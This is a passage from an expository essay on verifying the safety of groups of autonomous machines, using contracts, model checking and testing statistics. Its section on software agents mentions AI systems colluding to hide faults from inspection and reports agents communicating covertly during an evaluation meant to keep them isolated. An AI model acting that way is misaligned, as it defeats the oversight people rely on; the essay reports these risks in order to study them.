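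A contract written as "if *E*, then *M*" lets an agent break its guarantee *M* without violating the contract, provided the assumption *E* fails later. Suppose the loaded hauler hits the surveyor at noon while the lane behind her is clear, and the empty hauler drives into the lane at five past twelve. Over the whole day, "the lane behind her is always clear" is false, so the loaded hauler has satisfied its contract. Abadi and Lamport prevent this by requiring the agent to satisfy *M* up to step *n* + 1 if the environment has satisfied *E* up to step *n*. The collision at noon is then a violation whatever happens later. The stronger form does not help when both haulers are already in the lane, because each assumption fails well before the collision.

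Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem gives conditions under which separate contracts add up to a guarantee for the whole group. Let *E* now stand for what the group as a whole assumes about the world outside it, and let the group have *n* members, each with an assumption *E*ᵢ and a guarantee *M*ᵢ. If the guarantees are safety properties, the central condition is

*E* ∧ *M*₁ ∧ … ∧ *M*ₙ → *E*ᵢ for every *i*

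where ∧ means "and". In words: the assumption about the outside world and all the members' guarantees must together be enough to make each member's assumption true. The guarantees must also imply the requirement for the group. (If a guarantee has a liveness part as well, the condition above may use only its safety part.)

An engineer can see on paper that the lane fails this test. Together, *M*₁ and *M*₂ guarantee that neither hauler ever reaches the surveyor. They still allow a hauler to be ten metres from her, and then the lane on its side of her is not clear. *M*₁ and *M*₂ therefore imply neither *E*₁ nor *E*₂, so the engineer has to strengthen the guarantees. Each hauler could guarantee to stay out of the lane while the other is in it.

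This new guarantee is hard to keep because both haulers might check the lane, find it empty and drive in at the same moment. Abadi and Lamport discuss a similar difficulty with two processes that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. One process changes only *a* and the other only *b*. Starting from 12 and 18, the second process reduces 18 to 6, then the first reduces 12 to 6, after which the numbers stay equal. In a more realistic version, each process copies the other's number and subtracts a moment later, when the copy might be out of date. This never causes an error, because each number changes only when it is the larger, so only one process can act at a time. An empty lane, however, lets both haulers enter, so they need something extra, such as an electronic token that only one of them can hold.

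### Circular guarantees

Contracts can depend on each other in a circle. Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with two numbers, *c* and *d*, which both start at 0. One process keeps copying *d* into *c*, and the other keeps copying *c* into *d*. Suppose the first process guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Both numbers stay at 0, as they would for any two processes with these contracts, because the first one to change its number would break its guarantee before the other had broken anything.

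Suppose instead that the first process guarantees that *c* eventually becomes 1 if *d* eventually does, and the second guarantees the reverse. The same two processes satisfy these contracts, since each would copy a 1 if one ever appeared, but none appears and both numbers stay at 0 for ever. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission" that do not happen at any particular instant, so no process fails first. Two haulers at opposite ends of the lane would fail in the same way if each waited for the other to come through first, because no soil would move even though neither had broken its contract.

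Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, point out that "*M*₁ if *M*₂" and "*M*₂ if *M*₁" do not in general imply "both *M*₁ and *M*₂". The inference is valid for safety properties if the guarantees concern separate agents, meaning that only an agent's own actions can break its guarantee. Without that restriction, *M*₁ and *M*₂ could be the same statement. For example, two machines might each guarantee that the site gate stays shut, provided that it stays shut. Both contracts are trivially true, even if the wind blows the gate open.

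"The hauler never reaches the surveyor" does not meet the restriction either, because she could walk into the side of a parked hauler. Engineers do better with guarantees about the hauler's own controls, such as never exceeding 1 metre per second in the lane. They then have to show separately that these guarantees are enough to protect her.

The argument about the first culprit also relies on behaviour that comes in steps, but real machines move continuously. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) addresses this by dividing time into short windows. If every agent keeps its guarantee throughout one window, every agent's assumptions hold in that window. A strengthened form of contract then requires each agent to keep its guarantee through the next window, and so on.

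### Safety contracts for a digger, a loader and a transporter

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden have applied contracts to a site much like the one by the stream. *Safety-Aware Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous System of Systems with UPPAAL* (Ali, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) models a digger that piles up material, a loader that transfers it and a transporter that takes it to a dump. The machines have to move 2,000 tons. A central program, the orchestrator, assigns the tasks and monitors progress.

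Each machine is modelled as a timed automaton, a diagram of states such as "digging", "waiting" and "charging", with clocks that limit how long things take. Six contracts apply to the group.

| Contract | Rule |
|---|---|
| Battery | A machine whose battery falls below 20 per cent while it is working goes to a safe state |
| Charging queue | At most one machine waits for an occupied charging station |
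| Start of loading | The loader works only when the transporter is in position |
| End of loading | A full transporter leaves the loading state within one time unit |
| Pile | The digger and the loader are never at the pile at the same time |
| Shutdown | After success or a breach of contract, all machines return to their home site |

Only the battery contract concerns one machine at a time. Each contract is a small automaton that monitors the machines and switches from "safe" to "unsafe" if they break the rule. Ali and colleagues then find a strategy for the group using Q-learning, in which a program estimates by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. The strategy determines, for example, when a machine should recharge and when it should swap its battery for a spare. Conditions in the model block moves that would break a contract, and simulated runs that encounter such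 moves incur a penalty or end early.

The group reached its target in about 600 time units. For each contract, the researchers ran 72 simulations of up to 3,000 time units with the learned strategy and observed no violations. Without the strategy, machines broke the battery contract in 78 of 327 runs, or about 24 per cent. For the pile contract, Ali and colleagues estimate a 22 to 30 per cent chance of a violation without it.

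This is a large improvement, but Mälardalen University's *When Machines Work Together*, written for a general audience, goes too far in calling the learned policies "provably safe", because the evidence is statistical. If the true chance of a violation were 4 per cent per mission, 72 runs in a row would still be free of violations about one time in 19. A site with that violation rate that ran one mission on each of 250 working days could expect ten violations a year. The study was also done entirely in simulation, and no person appears in any of the six contracts.

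The results also do not test the composition condition. In the battery contract, for instance, the "assumption" is that a machine is working with less than 20 per cent charge. That charge level triggers the machine's own response, whereas an assumption such as "the lane is clear" depends on what others do. Ali and colleagues learn about the group by simulating all the machines together, so they do not have to derive its safety from separate guarantees.

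An earlier project at the university, SUCCESS, dealt with quarries and involved the vehicle maker Volvo. According to the *SUCCESS Final Technical Report*, the researchers evaluated their safety framework for both the individual and emergent behaviour of machines such as autonomous haulers.

### Emergent behaviour in a robot cloakroom

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interaction between agents and that nobody programmed into any single agent. The trap in the lane is an example, since neither hauler's program contains an instruction to trap anyone. Emergence can also be useful. Designers of robot swarms give many simple robots the same local rules and rely on the group's emergent behaviour to get a job done.

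*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage process for making the case that such a swarm is safe. Its example is a public cloakroom in which robots store and fetch jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Engineers define the scope of the safety case, write requirements for the swarm, and decide what data and test environments they need. They then design the robots' behaviour, verify it against the requirements, and test the swarm where it will work. Each stage supplies evidence for the safety case, and engineers can return to an earlier stage if they find problems.

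The second stage distinguishes the process from safety work on individual robots. One requirement is that the robots collectively come within two metres of a human fewer than 10 times in 1,000 seconds of faultless operation. If 20 robots each approached somebody once in that time, no single robot would seem intrusive, but the swarm would have made more than twice as many approaches as the requirement allows. Engineers cannot divide the limit equally among the robots, because each robot's share would be less than half an approach. The robots have to coordinate, or the designers have to choose local rules that keep the total low.

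The requirements also cover partial breakdowns. When motors or radios fail, for example, the limit is looser, at fewer than 20 approaches. If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, encounters with people are allowed to increase by less than 10 per cent. Abeywickrama and colleagues chose these numbers as examples, based on the hazards, the available measurements and the robots' limitations.

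Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* by checking two requirements for a small version of the cloakroom. Five robots had to find three carriers (platforms for transporting jackets) in an arena 3.7 metres square and take them to a deposit area. The first requirement was that no robot enter a red zone in front of the fire exit and that at most one at a time be in an amber zone around it. The second was that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots stand still outside the deposit area for more than ten seconds. With five robots, this means that none may, since one robot is 20 per cent of the swarm.

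The researchers ran 1,000 trials of the swarm in a simple simulator, 10 in a simulator with realistic physics and 5 with physical robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also fed the simulation data into a mathematical model and used a model checker to examine about 55 properties. The model counts how many robots are searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding a collision, rather than tracking each one, so there are far fewer joint states to check.

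The fire-exit requirement failed in both simulators and with the physical robots. The model checker produced a trace in which a robot enters the red zone at time step 11. The table gives the average time per trial that the swarm spent in each situation.

| Situation | Realistic simulator | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
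| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The simulator correctly predicted the violation but underestimated its extent, as the physical robots crowded the amber zone for four times as long as the simulated ones. The physical trials provide the strongest evidence, even though there were only five and the cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, once for almost 23 seconds. The agreement between the model checker and the simulators is weaker evidence, because the model's numbers came from the simulators.

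Robots entered the red zone, which is unsurprising because they wandered at random and had no instruction to avoid the exit. A single robot could have done the same. The amber rule is a better example of a group requirement, because any one robot may enter the zone and breaking the rule takes at least two. In the simple simulation, the robots also spent more time avoiding collisions than doing their jobs. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving without making progress. They suggest random time limits on avoidance, and a radio beacon to keep robots away from the exit.

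### Groups of software agents

Software agents can also follow sensible rules that fail in combination. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of such groups into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether their cooperation is desirable. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not, for example when they are sellers who should be competing.

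All three could occur on a building site. Two haulers from different manufacturers might both want to let an ambulance through but pull over to opposite sides, which would be miscoordination. If two contractors are paid by the load, their haulers might crowd the lane until both contractors deliver less, which would be conflict. Cooperation between haulers is normally welcome, but a hauler's software and the program that inspects it should not cooperate to hide faults, which would be collusion. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a problem for safety schemes that set AI systems against each other.

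Researchers tested for miscoordination by having two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model that is now several generations old, clear a path for an ambulance. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Each convention works well if everybody follows it, so testing one model among copies of itself would not have revealed the problem.

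More capable agents may avoid some of these failures by talking to each other. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common for this reason, except where decisions must be very fast or communication would use too many resources. They are less optimistic about conflict, because a more capable agent may also be better at pursuing its own side's interests.

The report also describes seven factors that make failures more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, lack of trust, security weaknesses and "emergent agency". Emergent agency means that individually harmless systems can together have goals or abilities that none of them has alone.

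Anyone who tests agents separately assumes that they will stay separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation the previous month had been communicating with each other although they were supposed to be isolated. Conclusions that depended on their isolation therefore no longer held.

### One controller for the whole group

One could object that this trouble comes entirely from letting machines decide separately, since a central controller could admit one hauler to the lane and hold the other back.

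A single controller for both haulers would solve much of this problem. It would know both positions, so neither hauler would have to assume what the other planned to do. They could not both claim an empty lane at the same moment or wait indefinitely for each other. A controller can also enforce limits on the group's total behaviour, such as the number of approaches to people. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same goals can coordinate if one announces what it will do and the others follow. However, somebody still has to foresee the danger of haulers entering a lane from both ends and forbid the controller to send them in that way. The controller's designers also have to consider the joint states of the haulers, which are many more than the states of a single hauler.

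The controller's orders also have to reach the machines. If the radio fails when a hauler is halfway through the lane, the hauler must follow a rule of its own, such as stopping after one second without a message. The controller must not admit another machine until it knows that the first one has left. These rules are also contracts, between the hauler and the controller. In Ali and colleagues' design, a breach of any contract triggers an order for all machines to return home. A machine without a signal would miss the order, and on the site by the stream the others might have to drive home through the lane.

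Some groups also have more than one owner. The loader might belong to a hire company and the haulers to two subcontractors, each with its own controller. Controllers that do not exchange information can send haulers into opposite ends of the lane as easily as independent haulers can drive in. Mälardalen University's *Safety Assurance of Cooperating Construction Equipment in Semi Automated Sites* mentions a lack of adequate standards and legislation on ownership and liability for such combined systems. Verification changes too, because a team that designs a whole group can divide the group's requirement into rules for the members, while a manufacturer that does not know which machines its hauler will meet has to state its assumptions so that others can check them. Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem serves this purpose, though when they published it they had applied it only to what they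 called toy examples.

People are the hardest part of the group to control centrally because they do not take orders from the software. The controller can ask the surveyor to leave the lane, but its plan depends on her doing so. It also has to detect that she is there. One requirement in *AERoS* is that the swarm operates only where people carry devices that reveal their location to the robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues validated all the other requirements in simulation but left this one out. If the controller on the building site relied on such a device and the surveyor left hers in the site office, it would treat the lane as empty while she was standing in it.

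## Prediction: what can be known about a group's future behaviour

A controller that sends a hauler into the lane because nobody seems to be there is predicting that the hauler will meet nobody before it comes out. Months earlier, the controller's designers predicted that everybody on the site would carry a location device. The surveyor, who sees the hauler coming, predicts that it will slow down. Any of these predictions can be wrong, and each requires different knowledge.

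The designers have to cover every situation the group might meet. They need to know how each machine behaves, how the machines affect each other, and how people, weather and terrain might affect the group. They have plenty of time to make predictions, but they know nothing about the specific conditions during any particular operation.

A working hauler needs information about where everyone is, what the other machines are about to do and how well it can brake on that day's mud, and it may have only a fraction of a second to predict what will happen next. It also needs to detect when its model of the site is out of date. Leahy and colleagues regard this as unsolved because existing runtime monitors were not designed for it. They would like an autonomous system to detect when changes have weakened its original verification and warn its users that it has become less reliable.

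The surveyor can't see the hauler's plan or tell whether its software has detected her, so she relies on what it did last time and on habits she formed around machines with drivers. These can lead her to trust it too much. *FormIDEAble* cites experiments in which people tended to follow rescue robots in emergencies, even after watching the robots behave incorrectly.

### Searching the reachable states

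Designers can answer some questions about a group's future behaviour by exhaustive search. If each of the two haulers can be at the loader, in the narrow lane or at the tip, the pair has 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. A hauler in the lane can leave it at either end. The designers want to rule out the state with both haulers in the lane.

A model checker starts with the first hauler at the loader and the second at the tip. It adds every joint state that the group can reach in one move, in this case by either hauler entering the lane. It then repeats this step from each new state. If the first hauler is already in the lane, the second can still drive in, so the search reaches the forbidden state after two moves. The program stops there and prints the trace, which shows the designers how the violation happens.

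Suppose the designers add an electronic token, and a hauler may be in the lane only while it holds the token. The search now finds two new states in each of the first three rounds and one in the fourth. The fifth round finds nothing new, so the search is complete. The group can reach eight of the nine joint states, all except the forbidden one. Unlike a hundred successful test drives, this result covers every run of the model, however long, because a run can only move among those eight states.

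Liveness properties, such as that a load eventually arrives, need a different search. The program looks for a loop of states that the group could repeat forever without delivering anything. This model has such a loop, because a hauler can keep entering the lane and backing out at the same end.

In *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave a procedure for such checks and presented it as a practical alternative to writing proofs by hand. Its running time is proportional to the length of the specification and to the size of the graph of joint states and moves.

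Real machines move continuously, so some methods work with regions instead of separate states. Suppose a hauler is driving at 5 metres per second and will not speed up. In the next two seconds it can travel at most 10 metres. If the surveyor is 14 metres ahead and walks at no more than 1.5 metres per second, she will be at least 11 metres from where the hauler is now. The regions they can reach do not overlap, so no collision is possible in those two seconds. If she starts 12 metres ahead, the regions do overlap, so the calculation can't rule out a collision. The result for 14 metres no longer holds if she runs. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a study that applied this kind of reachability analysis to two autonomous vehicles on a three-lane road, with a wrong-way driver coming towards them.

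### What each additional machine costs

The amount of computation an exhaustive search needs depends on the number of joint states, which grows very quickly as machines or people are added. Suppose designers divide the site into 100 stretches of track and allow four speeds, so that each machine has 400 states. Three machines have 400³ = 64 million joint states. Including the surveyor, who can be on any of the 100 stretches, raises this to 6.4 billion. Ten machines without her have 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶.

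A computer that checks a million joint states per second would need about a minute for the three machines, under two hours for the three machines and the surveyor, and more than three trillion years for ten machines. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, note that this growth often makes model checking infeasible for more than a few agents.

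Engineers can reduce the number of states that must be checked individually. Some programs represent a huge set of states with a single formula and process the whole set at once. Designers can also leave details out of the model, as Abeywickrama and colleagues did when they counted the cloakroom robots instead of tracking each one. But a model checker examines only the model, so its result does not cover anything the designers left out. Leahy and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable for "unknown unknowns", the aspects of the surroundings that nobody anticipated and so nobody can model.

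### Probabilistic model checking

An ordinary model checker can represent a burst brake hose only as possible or impossible. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each change of state and calculates how likely the group is to reach a given state.

Suppose a hauler is following the surveyor through the lane. In each second, there is a probability of 0.9 that it is still following her at the end of that second, 0.0999 that she gets out safely, and 0.0001 that it touches her. Write *x* for the probability that it touches her before she gets out. Either this happens in the next second, or the hauler is still following her and faces the same probability again, so

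*x* = 0.0001 + 0.9*x*

and *x* = 0.001. For a real model, the program solves a large system of such equations, with one unknown for each joint state. If the model leaves some choices open, such as which hauler goes first, the program can calculate the highest and lowest probability over all the ways of making them.

The result is exact for the model, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numbers in the model. If the true probability of contact in each second is 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the correct answer is double the calculated one, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. A probability of 0.001 means that about one passage in a thousand would end in a contact, but the surveyor can't tell from it which one. When there are too many states to solve the equations, researchers often estimate the probability from a sample of simulated runs, which adds a margin of error.

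Luckcuck and colleagues list several uses of these methods on groups. One study used the probabilistic model checker PRISM on a swarm of robots that search for food. Another analysed three robots that carry an object to a goal together without a central controller.

### Questions that no program can answer in general

A manufacturer of haulers would like to know that its design is safe on a site with any number of machines, not just two or three. In *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986), Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that this kind of problem is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every design.

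Such problems are hard because a group of agents can act as a computer, with each agent as one memory cell, so a larger group has more memory. Asking whether a group of some size can reach a forbidden state then amounts to asking whether a computer program with unlimited memory ever stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that this question is undecidable, meaning no general method can answer it. According to *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012), the problem for groups of agents is undecidable even when they are simple, with a fixed size, and stand in a ring and communicate by passing round a single token.

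Some classes of system have a cutoff, which *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) defines as a number *c* such that a specification holds for systems of every size if it holds for all systems with up to *c* members. Kouvaros and Lomuscio establish cutoffs for one class of multi-agent systems, test the method on a robotic example and build it into an existing model checker. If the cutoff for a hauler design were four, the manufacturer could verify a group of forty machines by checking groups of up to four. But a cutoff helps only if someone can work out what it is, and the 2013 paper shows that the general problem can remain undecidable even where cutoffs exist. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) also deals with groups of unknown size. In its example, a swarm of robots attacks a position defended by a robot cannon, and the task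 is to show that no number of attackers can reach a forbidden state.

Designers may also want to know whether the machines *could* keep everybody safe if they used the right strategy. Alternating-time temporal logic has a notation for this:

⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ □ *ok*

means that the team *A* has a joint strategy that keeps *ok* true at every moment, whatever everybody else does. *A* could be the two haulers, and *ok* could mean that no moving machine is touching the surveyor.

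The question becomes undecidable if each member of the team sees only part of the situation but remembers everything it has seen. Under any strategy, a hauler must then do the same thing after any two histories that look the same to it. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave the first published proof of this result, for which researchers had long cited unpublished work by Yannakakis.

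Their proof needs only three agents. For any Turing machine (an idealised computer with an unlimited tape), they construct a game in which the first two agents can keep *ok* true for ever exactly if the machine never halts. The third agent's choices split the game into many possible histories, each of which represents a cell of the tape or the border between two cells. Any two neighbouring histories look the same to one of the first two agents, so that agent must act the same way in both. This carries information from one cell to the next. Any action that does not match the machine's next step leads to an error state, so the two agents can avoid an error state only by simulating the computation correctly. A program that could decide whether they have a winning strategy could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine halts.

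*Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is decidable if the agents' observations form a hierarchy, in which each agent sees everything that the agent below it sees. A loader with a mast camera covering the whole site, a hauler that receives part of the camera's picture and a second hauler that receives part of what the first receives would form such a hierarchy. Two haulers that each look round a different corner would not, because each sees something the other doesn't.

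These proofs rule out a program that could take any hauler design and certify it for groups of every size. They do not make any particular site unpredictable. With three machines and a finite model, the search for reachable states always ends. The question about strategies is also decidable for a shift of fixed length, because there are only finitely many strategies, though there may be far too many to try in practice.

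### Prediction from testing

Instead of building a model, engineers can run the machines and count failures. Suppose a group fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is

e^(−λ*n*)

which falls to 5 per cent when λ*n* is about 3. If the group has run for *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n* per hour. With any higher rate, such a clean record would have had a probability of less than 5 per cent. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for instance, the group may still fail as often as once in 333 hours.

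*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists how many failure-free hours engineers need for different failure rates. The last column of the table converts the hours for 95 per cent confidence into years of non-stop operation by one machine.

| Failure rate to be shown | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 99% confidence | Years for one machine (95%) |
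|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| Below 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| Below 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| Below 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

The same arithmetic works for trips. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the haulers keep to the limit of one contact in 25 million trips, a contractor would need 75 million trips without a contact. At 25,000 trips a year, that would take 3,000 years.

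Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an even stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing 10,000 copies of such a system at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also examine two ways to shorten the test. One is to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers have already removed. In an experiment with one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

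The other is to have several teams write separate versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently in one hour out of 10,000, at least two of them fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. Independence would be even less plausible for two haulers with the same software, since both would mistake the same kneeling surveyor for a mound of soil.

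### When a clean record stops counting

Ladkin and Littlewood set out several assumptions on which the 3/*n* rule depends. The probability of failure must stay constant, and a failure must not depend on what happened in earlier runs. The testers must notice every failure. Above all, the software must stay the same, and its future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as the test inputs.

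"Exactly" is meant literally. Some software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it no longer performs its normal function. The maker's operating records will usually contain no instances of this. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail each time it does, even though the inputs are otherwise identical to those in the records. Conditions can also matter in ways that the developers don't suspect. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

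Littlewood and Wright examine what should happen when a safety-critical program fails its test. After the programmers find and remove the fault, the engineers must decide how long the next failure-free test should be. Updating a hauler's software raises the same question even if there has been no failure.

These assumptions are harder to satisfy for a group than for a single machine, because each machine is part of the others' conditions. If the manufacturer updates only the loader, the haulers run the same software as before, but the loader may now signal earlier or stand somewhere else. A thousand hours with one hauler in the lane are not evidence about how the group will behave with two. Data from a dry summer are not evidence about November either, unless the engineers can argue that mud makes no difference.

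### Modelling what people will do

*FormIDEAble* includes people in its model by treating their responses as partly random. In its main example, a rescue robot finds someone who has fallen during an evacuation. The robot can call one of the few professional first responders or ask for help from a nearby survivor, who may refuse.

The researchers model this situation as a priced timed Markov decision process. The robot chooses some of the moves, people make others with given probabilities, clocks record how long everything takes, and each sequence of events accumulates a cost. A separate program estimates whether a survivor will agree to help by checking for signs that the survivor and the fallen person identify with the same social group, since people tend to follow the expectations of groups they feel part of.

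The model can answer two kinds of question about a strategy: how probable it is that a requirement will hold, and what the expected cost will be. The robot's software looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost that satisfies

P(◇ *G* ∧ cost ≤ *B*) ≥ *p*

where *G* might mean that the fallen person has received help, *B* is a limit such as the longest acceptable wait, and *p* is the required probability.

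The researchers tested this in 4,000 runs of an evacuation simulator, comparing the model's predictions of whether help would arrive within a time limit with what happened. Under the stricter of two limits, at least 93 per cent of the predictions that help would arrive in time were right, and the model predicted at least 94 per cent of the timely arrivals. Under the looser limit, both figures were at least 99 per cent. With 800 evacuees and only nine first responders, evacuations were faster when the robot chose between asking survivors and calling first responders than when it always asked survivors. They were about as fast as when it always called first responders, although it called them less often.

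It is unclear how much this reveals about real people, because the program that estimates people's willingness to help was trained on 100 runs of the same simulator that the researchers used for the test. The results therefore show only that the method can predict simulated people whose behaviour it was trained on. The researchers acknowledge that people in real emergencies may behave differently, and they plan to use data on real crowds.

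The calculation also took about 2.25 seconds on average with five survivors and five victims, which is acceptable for deciding whom to call. A loaded hauler at 8 metres per second would travel 18 metres in that time. Such a prediction could therefore help the site's controller decide whether to ask the surveyor to leave the lane, but it would come too late for emergency braking.

### Combining formal models with simulation

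A formal model covers every sequence of events but leaves out most of the physics. Detailed simulation includes more of the physics, but it is limited to the runs there is time for. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) use a formal model to find sequences that might be dangerous, then simulate those in detail.

In their first example, a worker fetches a part, puts it in front of a robot and starts the robot from a control panel. A laser scanner stops the robot if the worker comes near, but a button on the panel overrides the scanner. The formal model records where the worker and the part are and whether the robot is running. It counts a collision whenever the worker is in the shared workspace while the robot is running. The researchers left out how long anything takes so that the search would include sequences in which the worker arrives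 before the robot has stopped.

To find the dangerous sequences, Huck and colleagues used a method that engineers normally use to build controllers. Given a model and a set of desirable final states, the method keeps all the behaviour from which those states can still be reached. They marked collisions as the desirable states, so the method returned every way to cause one. In under a second it produced a model with 90 states, which contained 22 sequences of up to ten human actions that led to a collision. In one of them, the worker starts the robot in override mode, fetches a part and puts it down in front of the moving robot.

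The simulator then replayed only the worker's actions and let the simulated robot react, including the delay before it stops. The researchers scored each sequence on how fast the robot was moving, how close it came to the worker and, if they collided, how hard it hit. For comparison, they also searched for dangerous sequences in the simulator alone, either choosing actions at random or using a program that learned to seek out high scores. They gave each method 500 simulation runs and repeated every test ten times. The combined method found significantly more dangerous sequences in both examples.

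The formal model and the simulation sometimes gave different results. A missed alarm is a sequence that seemed safe in the formal model but was dangerous in the simulation, and a false alarm is the reverse.

| | Fetching and placing a part | Assembling several parts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous in both | 22 | 44 |
| Missed alarms | 1 | 11 |
| False alarms | 0 | 39 |

In the more complicated task, the formal model missed a fifth of the 55 sequences that turned out to be dangerous, and nearly half of its 83 alarms were false. The false alarms came mainly from dividing the workspace too coarsely, and they only wasted computing time. The missed sequences are more serious. In some of them, a worker bending over the workpiece accidentally pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. The formal model did not represent such accidents in enough detail, and the researchers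 learned of them only through searches in the simulator. There may be other dangerous sequences that neither method found.

Huck and colleagues suggest making the formal model more cautious, or giving part of the computing time to a search that does not use the model. They also point out that a simulator can differ from the real workplace just as a formal model differs from the simulator. Their study had one robot, one worker and flaws that the researchers had deliberately built in, so it does not show how well the method would work for three machines whose flaws nobody knows.

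### Does safety require prediction?

The definition of safety requires that somebody or something can predict violations. It is debatable whether this ability is part of *being* safe or only of *knowing* that a group is safe.

Suppose three palm-sized robots sweep the floor of the site office with soft brushes. Nobody has modelled them, tested them or thought about what they might do, and the robots themselves predict nothing, yet they seem perfectly safe. A defender of the definition can answer that anybody who picked one up could predict that it would never injure anyone, and that the definition depends only on what people *can* predict.

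That answer fails in a slightly different case. Suppose the haulers run on learned software that nobody can analyse. The software happens to stop a hauler automatically whenever a person is within thirty metres, and no possible run of the site contains a contact. Nobody can predict this, and no feasible amount of testing would show it. The group still satisfies □ ¬*c* in the terms of formal verification, because whether a set of runs contains a contact does not depend on what anybody knows. Littlewood, quoted by Butler and Finelli, relies on the same distinction when he remarks that a system might achieve extremely high reliability even though engineers could not assure themselves of it in an acceptable time.

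A group that has avoided harm only by luck can still be unsafe. Suppose that the two haulers with the faulty rule for the lane work for 2,000 hours and, by chance, never enter it from both ends while the surveyor is inside. Nobody is hurt, but few people would call the group safe. A simple explanation is that a collision was possible all along. This is simpler than saying that the group was unsafe because nobody foresaw the danger. The group would have been just as unsafe if an engineer had foreseen the collision and done nothing about it.

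The best argument for including prediction is that autonomous agents' surroundings change. The haulers with the unexplained reflex are harmless as long as the possible runs stay the same. If the contractor adds a fourth machine or the manufacturer updates the software, the haulers may become dangerous, and nobody will notice until somebody is hurt. To stay safe through such changes, a group needs someone or something that recognises new dangers in time. Also, when heavy machines that work close to people are harmless, it is usually because a designer has set a speed limit or the software estimates where people are going.

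The best reply is that this makes prediction a cause of safety rather than a part of it. Regular maintenance also keeps haulers safe, but a hauler with sound brakes is not unsafe just because no mechanic has checked them.

This reply is convincing for the designers' predictions, because the machines would behave the same way if the contractor lost every model and test report. It is less convincing for predictions that the machines make as they work. A hauler that brakes because its software has estimated where the surveyor will be in two seconds depends on that estimate as much as on its brakes. Without the estimate, the possible runs would include collisions.

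The lost reports would matter to the site manager, however. Someone has to decide in the morning whether the surveyor may go out among the machines, and can't base that decision on a fact nobody can know. For that purpose, it makes sense to require prediction even from a group that would be harmless without it, although the definition will then sometimes count a harmless group as unsafe.

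## Avoidance: acting in time, and depending on others to do so

Suppose a hauler is 10 metres from the surveyor and driving towards her at 5 metres per second. It hasn't touched her yet, but if she keeps walking towards it, it will hit her whatever its software does, because it can't stop in the distance left. Somebody or something has to act before the group gets into such a state. Designers need to know from which states the group can still avoid violating a requirement, and what each machine has to rely on the others to do.

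### The safe set

A safe set is a set of non-violating states in which the agents always have some action that keeps them in the set. This must hold whatever people, weather and terrain do within the environment assumptions, which are what the specification assumes about them. Agents that stay in a safe set never reach a violation. Avoiding only the violating states is not enough, because some other states lead to a violation whatever the agents do next.

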